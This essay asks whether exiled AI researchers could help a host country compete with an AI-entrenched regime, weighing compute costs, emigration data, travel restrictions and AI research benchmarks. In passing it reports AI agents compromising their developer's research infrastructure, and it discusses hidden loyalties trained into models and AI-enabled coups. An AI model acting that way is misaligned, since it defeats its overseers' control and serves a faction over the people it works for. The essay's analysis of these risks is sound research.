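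A European host would still struggle. If the European Union has less than 5% of the world total, its AI chips come to fewer than 750,000 H100 equivalents, well below what Anthropic alone was using, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different counts. A European laboratory can also rent chips in America, but only as long as the American government allows it. In this respect a small host is better off than Britain was in 1942, because nobody could have rented time at Oak Ridge.

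### What a leading model costs

Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. A rich university could not afford that, but a medium-sized state could.

But competing costs more than one final training run. Developers first do many smaller runs to find which methods work. OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 on such experiments, and Epoch AI found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Laboratories also need compute to run finished models for customers, which took about half of OpenAI's total compute in 2025.

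Anthropic's accounts give a better idea of the total cost. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. According to the company's filing for a stock-market listing, the cost jumped because $5 billion of the quarter's total was for compute on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than the same compute under contracts lasting several years (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company therefore paid this higher rate for about half of its compute bill, and a new laboratory in a hurry would presumably have to pay it for nearly everything.

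To get cheaper compute, Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion over roughly two decades, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Few governments could commit that much. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026 alone, and even that would not meet demand.

A host that preferred to build its own data centre would pay about $38 billion up front for one that draws a gigawatt of power, and another $0.9 billion a year to run it, on Epoch AI's figures. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At the same ratio, a laboratory with as much compute as Anthropic had then would need about 1.3 gigawatts:

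1.19 million ÷ 1.74 million × 1.9 GW ≈ 1.3 GW, and 1.3 × $38 billion ≈ $49 billion

Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the host might need somewhat less. But Anthropic has grown a great deal since, so $49 billion would only put the host among the leaders of late 2025. The entire Manhattan Project cost about $35 billion at today's prices.

### How a laboratory's money divides

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese AI companies. The Chinese companies published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic are less certain because they come from press reports of its internal projections. They also do not separate staff costs from other costs.

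| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

Compute made up 70% of spending at Anthropic, 57% at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai. Anthropic's own filing implies a lower share, 53%, for the first half of 2026. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in that period, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its revenue was $16.3 billion and its operating loss $0.7 billion, which implies total operating expenses of about $17 billion. In the third quarter, compute was about 57% of the $17.5 billion total reported by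 Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That total includes a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the charge, the share would be nearer 65%.

In an older Epoch AI study, hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing particular models, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Staff made up a larger share there partly because the study excluded the cost of serving customers.

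Los Alamos received only 4% of the Manhattan Project's money, while the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford received 84%. Equipment cost more than researchers in both the Manhattan Project and recent AI development, but the gap was much wider in the 1940s.

The comparison is loose. The 4% for Los Alamos covered buildings and apparatus as well as salaries, and much of the Oak Ridge money paid construction workers and plant operators. An AI company's rent covers the cloud company's staff, electricity and profit, so some of what looks like spending on machines also goes to wages. It is also unclear which part of an AI company corresponds to Oak Ridge, because researchers use chips for experiments, much as Otto Frisch used uranium at Los Alamos, and the same chips later produce the finished model. If research compute counts as research, Anthropic spent as much as 72% of its money in 2025 on research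 and people, and the resemblance to the Manhattan Project largely disappears.

The figures suggest that a country hosting AI researchers would need to fund their compute as well as their salaries. In the 1930s, a foundation could keep a physicist in work by paying half a salary. Many countries could pay the $48 million that MiniMax's entire staff cost for nine months, but the compute those people used cost nearly four times as much, and MiniMax was a small company by American standards.

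### Russian technology workers after 2022

The largest recent exodus of technical workers from an authoritarian state began when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That December, Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists had left and not come back, around a tenth of the industry's workforce. He added that most of them still worked for Russian companies from abroad, though he had an obvious interest in stressing this.

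Johannes Wachs, who studies software developers, tracked departures from Russia using data that the government did not control. He compared the locations that programmers listed on GitHub, a website for sharing code, in early 2021 and November 2022. By November 2022, 11.1% of the Russian developers had listed a new country, against 2.8% of developers in similar countries in the region. Another 13.2% had removed or obscured their location, so the true share who left could be much higher. Those who left had been more active and better connected than those who stayed.

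Wachs estimated that the arrivals raised the number of developers in Armenia by 42% and in Georgia by 94%. Neither country had the industry to support their work, so both were in much the same position as Turkey in the 1930s. Both figures include all kinds of programmers, only a small minority of whom can have been AI researchers.

The Russian government tried to keep IT workers in the country by offering them cheap mortgages and deferring their military service. In September 2022 it also exempted many of them from the call-up for the war.

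One group of emigrants kept access to computing hardware. Yandex, the Russian search company, had a Dutch parent that sold the Russian business in 2024 and kept a data centre in Finland and more than a thousand staff outside Russia. The parent renamed itself Nebius and now rents out AI compute. In September 2025 it signed a contract with Microsoft worth at least $17 billion. These engineers started with a foreign parent company, a working data centre beyond the Russian government's reach and access to Western capital, which an individual refugee would not have.

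### Chinese researchers abroad and at home

China has trained a large share of the world's AI researchers, many of whom work in the United States. MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, counted researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, and classified their origin by the country of their first degree. It estimated that 47% of top researchers in 2022 had taken that degree in China, up from 29% in 2019. The share of top researchers working in China rose from 11% to 28%, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%.

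Most of this change could have come from young researchers who never left China, although people often attribute it to researchers returning. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment followed up on 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American universities and companies in 2019. It found that 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to China. A study of DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose cheap and capable models surprised the industry in early 2025, found that more than half of its researchers had studied and worked only in China, while about a quarter had spent time in the United States.

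MacroPolo and Carnegie both relied on published papers, so their counts miss researchers whose employers keep results secret. The leading laboratories have published less and less since 2022, and the researchers a host country most wants to recruit may be the hardest to count.

### Recruiting scientists from the United States

In 2025 the American government cut research funding and froze grants at several universities, and other governments responded by trying to recruit researchers. That May the European Commission announced "Choose Europe", a €500 million programme to attract researchers from 2025 to 2027. At the end of the year Canada announced C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers over a longer period.

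Early recruitment was small. Aix-Marseille University in France offered places worth €15 million in total and received 298 applications within weeks, but the first group to arrive, in June 2025, had eight people. In a poll by the journal *Nature* that spring, three-quarters of about 1,600 respondents said they were considering leaving the United States. The poll is a poor forecast because readers chose whether to answer, and people who consider moving may not move. *Nature* also found that American scientists made about a third more applications for jobs abroad through its careers site in the first three months of 2025 than a year before, which is better evidence because it records what people did.

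These programmes recruit scientists in general, and the Marseille scheme favoured subjects that the American cuts had hit, such as climate and health. The programmes have much less to offer an AI researcher at a leading company. Choose Europe's entire €500 million would have paid for about five days of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026.

### Limits on leaving

China now restricts foreign travel by some of its AI experts. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) refers to reports that the authorities had already stopped senior AI engineers from travelling abroad for fear that Western companies would poach them. The Slovenian technology magazine Monitor reported in *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) that, by late September, founders of promising start-ups and leading researchers and managers at companies such as DeepSeek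 and Alibaba needed permission from the central authorities even for short private trips abroad. The restrictions had also been extended to their spouses and children. Some leading researchers had faced such restrictions for years.

A separate regulation took effect on 15 September 2026. It lets Chinese authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if those citizens endanger industrial or technological security by breaking technology export or import rules, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return.

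The Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, said that the measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities and would not affect ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel. That may well be true of most travellers, but an AI engineer who takes a job abroad could easily be accused of exporting technology, since much of what the new employer wants is technical knowledge. The statement also concerns only the published regulation, not the separate requirement to ask permission for a holiday.

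Companies that move abroad may also remain subject to their home government's control. In April 2026 China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer with Chinese roots that was by then based in Singapore.

Democratic countries limit movement too, but more mildly and mostly through contracts. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used agreements to bar some of its British staff from joining a competitor for up to a year. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used such clauses selectively. A year is a long time in this field, but employees can leave the country and are usually paid while they wait.

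Germany let most of its refugee scientists leave in the 1930s. A regime that understood the value of its AI experts would have good reason to keep them from leaving, and the Chinese rules suggest that at least one government understands that value.

### What a researcher can carry

A researcher who leaves the country can take methods, judgement and a memory of which approaches failed. The methods include details that papers leave out, such as how to clean training data, how to keep a training run on tens of thousands of chips from breaking down, and in what order to teach a model skills. Judgement is knowing from early results which experiment deserves more compute. Much of this is what Polanyi called tacit knowledge.

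Knowing what failed may be the most valuable knowledge a researcher brings, since laboratories use most of their research compute on experiments. Someone who remembers that ten approaches did not work can save a host from trying them. If this saves a lot of compute, companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments and can put a greater share of their compute into final training runs. Epoch AI compared three companies and found that MiniMax's spending fitted this prediction but Z.ai's did not. With so few companies to compare, nobody can yet say how much a follower saves. The knowledge also goes out of date, perhaps within a year or two, as methods change.

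Researchers who move leave behind the chips and the power stations and cooling systems that keep them running. They also leave behind most of the data, including records of how customers use a model, which a new laboratory can build up only by attracting its own customers.

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are small enough to carry. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an inexpensive portable drive. Security and the law stop researchers from taking them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and the software that manages them while secretly starting a company in China. An exile from a hostile regime might not mind breaking its laws, but leading laboratories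 guard their weights more closely than their documents. A host would also need compute to run the stolen model, and still more to improve it.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so a refugee may not need to carry any. A team in a poor country can download a good model and adapt it for far less than it would cost to train one. The team can then use AI and change it to some extent, but it will depend on somebody else for the next model.

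### Two laboratories that former employees started

Anthropic is the clearest case of people who left a leading laboratory and built another. Its founders had worked at OpenAI, where several of them helped to develop GPT-3 and to find how a model's performance improves with more compute. OpenAI had published both pieces of work, but few people had experience doing it. The founders set up Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021 and raised $124 million that May. The company later raised larger sums, including billions from Amazon and Google, which also supplied the compute. It released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023.

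By the end of 2025 Anthropic was using more than a million H100 equivalents. The founders' expertise attracted the company's first investors and produced its early models, but they never had to change countries. They needed no new visas to stay close to their former colleagues, the American cloud companies and the world's largest pool of risk capital.

Three researchers from the Paris offices of Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in the city in April 2023. Arthur Mensch, from DeepMind, had worked on an influential study of how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, from Meta, had helped build that company's first Llama model. The three raised €105 million about two months after founding the company, before they had a product, so investors were paying almost entirely for what the founders knew.

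That September they released Mistral 7B, a small model whose weights anyone could download. In the company's own tests, it beat a Llama 2 model from Meta that was nearly twice its size. The team had built its software and data from scratch in about three months. The team thanked CoreWeave, an American company that rents out chips, and the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. For a model of this size, a few experienced people using other organizations' computers could match a much richer company within half a year.

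Mistral has found it harder to keep up as models have grown. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion (about $2 billion), a very large sum for a European start-up, mostly from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. A year later, Anthropic was spending more than $100 million a day on compute, a rate at which Mistral's €1.7 billion would have lasted less than three weeks.

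## Whether exiled experts could matter after AI-enabled entrenchment

The émigrés helped the Allies build an atomic bomb because four conditions held at the same time:

1. They could leave. Germany dismissed them and let most of them go.
2. Their skills were scarce. There were few nuclear physicists, and most of the British ones had already gone into radar.
3. A host power outside Germany's reach had vast resources.
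4. That host chose to use them while there was still time to finish.

The rest of the history suggests that each condition was necessary. Fritz Houtermans reached Kharkov but could not leave, and the Soviet police handed him to the Gestapo. Britain had enough physicists of its own to work on radar, so the émigrés made little difference there. Turkey recruited refugees eagerly but had no industry to support their work. The Soviet government received a proposal for a bomb in 1940 and ignored it.

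AI-enabled entrenchment could remove any of the four. Applying the history of the bomb to such a regime is an analogy from a single well-documented case, and the evidence about AI is only a few years old.

### How AI could entrench a regime

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that nobody has ever seized or held a country alone. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can stall, leak or resign. AI systems that replaced them would remove that check. The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace staff with AI that is loyal only to him. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army and the civil service then adopt. Or a small group could keep for itself AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

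Dictatorships often weaken when the ruler dies, the heirs quarrel or officials stop believing in the cause. In an earlier paper, *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AI need not have these weaknesses. It could store a detailed record of its goals in many digital copies, correct errors by comparing them, and test each new AI system against the record. The three think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

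That is a claim about what would be technically possible, and it gives little indication of what is likely. An earlier post, Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of its author's case that this century is unusually important, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* is much more thorough, but a ruler would still need AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given. As recently as September 2026, OpenAI said it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that improves itself and stays aligned with human intentions.

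If an exiled AI researcher's knowledge goes out of date within a year or two, a regime that lasts a decade will outlast it. Whether exiles could matter therefore doesn't depend on whether a regime could last millions of years.

Entrenchment could also make it harder for experts to leave. The Nazi government wanted its Jewish scientists gone, whereas China already makes some AI experts ask permission to travel. A regime with capable AI could watch all these experts constantly, which used to take a large staff of informers. It might equally decide it no longer needed them and let them go, but then other countries would probably have less use for them too.

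### Do human experts stay scarce?

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of a researcher's judgement, the ability to choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. They wrote eight new problems in AI research, such as selecting training data, and kept them secret so no model could have seen the answers. The model or person being tested only described experiments. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reported back, so programming skill did not affect the result. Each run could use the chip for up to 40 hours.

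Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, did the same tasks under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much chip time each model and the best expert needed to reach a given score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model's rating was 2.

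The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Leading models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final solutions, ignoring how quickly they reached them, doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

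This is strong evidence that one valuable skill is becoming cheap, but the test favored the models in some ways. Every problem came with a quick and reliable score, which real research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never tried this version, so they might have done worse too. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance. Nobody in the test had to decide which problem was worth working on.

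The models did not invent anything either. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the submitted solutions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. This does not show that human experts will stay scarce, because the experts' solutions contained no new components either, and about nine in ten used only published methods or combinations of them. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for anyone to have a new idea.

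Problems in mathematics give more room for originality. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents solved a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. They proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. The effort began on 1 September 2026. OpenAI gave separate groups of agents different versions of the question, so some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from other problems, told them about that solution, and passed the best ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the effort began. Another model took 17 more hours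 to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Waldinger's figures imply that German and Austrian universities had about 340 physicists before the dismissals. A country that wanted more physicists in 1940 had to train them for years or take them from elsewhere, while OpenAI needed only enough chips to run more agents. An agent isn't equivalent to a physicist, though, and 10,000 agents running the same model don't have 10,000 different backgrounds. People also still chose the problems, decided where to send the agents and steered them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline and mathematicians at OpenAI in its summary, and both seem fair.

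Ordinary work at OpenAI shows the same division of labour. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August research staff were getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every day a person worked. Until June, the agents' total effort had been less than the staff's. But people still set the priorities and decided which ideas to pursue, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

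If a few tasks still require people, those tasks could become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, where a shortage in one holds back the whole. Better AI gradually shrinks the share that only humans can do, but an exile who can do those tasks is very valuable while any remain. In a model of full automation, such as the one in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), none remain because AI supplies all the research labour. Better software then provides either more AI researchers on the same chips or more capable ones.

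It is uncertain how close the leading companies are to that point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no more people or chips. Each one-point rise on an index of general AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9% and rising. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the calculation left out improvements in the choice of experiments. When they added these, progress became self-sustaining over most of the plausible range, but only if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, the result held over only part of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The regime's lead would therefore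 be most likely to keep accelerating once the regime no longer needed experts, when those who had left would also be worth least to anyone else.

### What exiles might still offer

Even if AI did most research, a host might want people it could trust to judge the results. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down part of its training system while staff added restrictions. A small host relying on models built elsewhere would have a worse problem, because a model could contain the kind of hidden loyalty Davidson and his co-authors describe. An exile who had worked on the regime's models might know where to look for it.

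The host would first have to trust the exile. Britain misjudged both Rudolf Peierls, whom it kept out of secret work in 1939, and Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy whom it cleared in 1941. An exile who brought a copy of the regime's best model would be even harder to assess, because an agent still loyal to the regime would bring one too. The model might also carry a hidden loyalty to the regime into the host's systems.

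Exiles could also describe what the regime's systems can do, how it guards its data centres and which of its claims are bluff. This knowledge can be very valuable even if the host invests little, so it is the contribution best suited to a poor country. But the regime would know who had left and could change whatever they knew about. After the Germans added two wheels to Enigma, the Polish codebreakers still understood the machine but could no longer keep up with it. A hidden loyalty trained into millions of copies of a model might take longer to change than a cipher.

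Another possibility is that exiles bring methods that save compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. One of them is a factor of 3 a year for the first stage of training, and the highest is a factor of 10 a year for the whole process. At those two rates, a host with a hundredth of the regime's compute would have to be ahead in methods by

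log 100 ÷ log 10 = 2 years, or log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

to train an equally capable model. Exiles who know the regime's current methods would bring the host level with it, which is a long way from being two years ahead. They would have to go on inventing better methods than the regime's researchers, human and artificial, and keep them secret. Small laboratories may also gain less from new methods. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that progress in the first stage of training was a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. At 1.5 a year, making up a hundredfold gap would take more than eleven years.

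Sometimes it is useful just to know that something can be done. Frisch and Peierls wanted their memorandum kept secret because even a rumour might give a German scientist the idea. OpenAI started its mathematical effort after hearing a rumour that two of the great open problems had been solved. An exile could bring a host such news in a single conversation. But a regime with 10,000 agents to spare could act on it within days, while a small host might know exactly what to try and lack the resources to do it.

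### A worked illustration

A simple formula shows how much a host's lack of resources could matter. Suppose that

output = talent^*a* × resources^(1−*a*)

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much talent matters compared with resources. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used the same form for scientists and compute. Now give the entrenched regime a talent of 1 and resources of 1, so that its output is also 1, and give the host 1.5 times the talent and 1% of the resources. If *a* is 0.5, the host's output is

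1.5^0.5 × 0.01^0.5 ≈ 1.22 × 0.1 ≈ 0.12

or about 12% of the regime's. If *a* is 0.1, it is

1.5^0.1 × 0.01^0.9 ≈ 1.04 × 0.016 ≈ 0.017

which is under 2%. The table gives the host's output for other amounts of resources, always with 1.5 times the regime's talent.

| Host's resources, compared with the regime's | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1/3 | *a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 122% | 114% | 104% |
| 50% | 87% | 72% | 56% |
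| 10% | 39% | 25% | 13% |
| 1% | 12% | 5% | under 2% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured *a* for a contest between states. The middle column has some basis. In this formula, a company that spends efficiently puts a share *a* of its budget into talent, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If AI takes over more of the research, that share should fall, making the right-hand column more realistic.

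With *a* at 0.5, a host with 1% of the regime's resources would need 100 times its talent to compensate. Jaffe and Sherburn's measure is similar, since they define twice the judgement as being worth twice the compute for experiments. On their tests, judgement improved about 85-fold from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5. The exiles would therefore have to be further ahead of the regime's researchers than Opus 5.5 is ahead of GPT-4.

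Some of the formula's omissions could change the answer completely. It fixes how easily talent can replace compute, which is what economists know least about. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. On their scale, 0 means that talent and compute are useless without each other, 1 gives the formula above, and higher numbers mean that one more easily replaces the other. One version of their model gave 2.58. The other, which assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models, gave a result indistinguishable from 0. If talent and compute are weighted equally, a host with 1.5 times the regime's talent and 1% of its compute would reach about 52% of its output on the first version and 1% on the second. The data consist of only 27 yearly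 observations and are partly guesswork, so they cannot settle which version is right.

The 52% figure, which looks encouraging for exiles, assumes that only people can supply research talent. If AI can do the research, the supply of talent also depends on compute. A host with 1% of the compute could run about 1% as many AI researchers, and it would lose its advantage of 1.5 unless the exiles could do something the AI could not.

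A large host can also reach an advantage of 1.5 much more easily than a small one can. If two countries start with equal talent and a fifth of one country's experts move to the other, the ratio becomes 1.2 to 0.8, or 1.5. A host that started with no experts would need 60% of the regime's experts to move there.

Finally, the formula cannot show a regime's lead growing from year to year, or a host that needs only one particular capability rather than high total output.

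### One entrenched state with strong rivals

Exiles would matter most if a regime had entrenched itself in one country while others had as much compute or nearly as much. This case most resembles the 1940s. In the formula, exiles multiply a host's output by the same factor whatever the host's size, but they can lift it past the regime only if it is already close. With 80% of the regime's resources, equal talent and *a* at 0.5, a host reaches 89% of the regime's output. With 1.5 times the talent, it reaches 110%. If *a* is only 0.1, the same advantage in talent raises the host only from 82% to 85%.

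About three-quarters of the world's AI compute is now in the United States, so a regime almost anywhere else would face at least one rival that was already ahead and had plenty of its own experts. That rival would probably value exiles more for what they knew about the regime than for their general ability, as Britain's intelligence service valued refugees who could understand a German general's slang.

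The host would still have to act quickly. More than two years passed between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and the American decision to make a full-scale effort to build a bomb, and the delay was not disastrous because Germany was hardly trying to build one. A host that spent two years vetting its AI refugees would probably find that most of what they knew was obsolete. Fear might make the host act faster, as it did in 1940, but it could also encourage a race in which the host took less care over safety or gave its own leaders the kind of AI that makes a coup possible. The exiles could then help to entrench a regime in the country that took them in.

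### A state with most of the world's compute

If the regime held most of the world's compute, the exiles would be like Frisch and Peierls with no United States to turn to. On the illustration's numbers, a host with 1% of the regime's resources would produce 2% to 12% as much as the regime, and a host with 10% would produce 13% to 39% as much. Several small hosts would therefore do much better by pooling their chips and sending the exiles to one place than by each starting a national laboratory. Governments find pooling hard even with a close ally, and the regime could offer any one of them cheap access to its models to persuade it to stay out.

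The regime could also disrupt the exiles' work in their host countries from a distance, which Germany could not do to the Manhattan Project's work in Tennessee. It might refuse to sell the hosts chips, cut off the computers they rented or break into their networks.

A small host's best hope would be a narrow goal. The Manhattan Project did not try to match Germany in tanks or aircraft, and a host might similarly concentrate on defending its networks or finding a flaw in the regime's systems. Almost any government could afford to spend a few million dollars on agents for one problem. But OpenAI's 10,000 agents ran on an internal model well ahead of anything the company had released, and a small host could not afford to train such a model. The host would have to start from whatever older model it could download. Getting unusual results from that model is probably where a few skilled exiles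 could make the largest difference for the least money.

### No independent rival

A regime with no independent rival would leave exiled experts without a host. *AGI and Lock-In* describes such a case, in which a single institution has enough power to defeat any outside threat. Even the most talented expert would then have no resources to work with, and the formula gives an output of zero when resources are zero.

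Experts could then affect the outcome only from inside, and mostly before the regime was secure. The scientists in Chicago learned in 1945 how little influence they had once the government had its plants and bombs. AI researchers have more influence while their employers still need them to choose problems, check results and test models for hidden behavior. The safeguards that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rely on people in that position. Under their proposals, developers would test models for hidden loyalties, train them to refuse to help anyone seize power, and give several institutions access to the most capable systems so that no small group has exclusive use of them.

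A ruler who kept power through AI would depend on whoever built it. An engineer can secretly build the AI to serve himself or a rival faction as easily as to serve the ruler, and the ruler may be unable to tell. Until AI can design and check its successors without human help, even a regime with no foreign enemies would have to keep some experts and worry about what they were doing.
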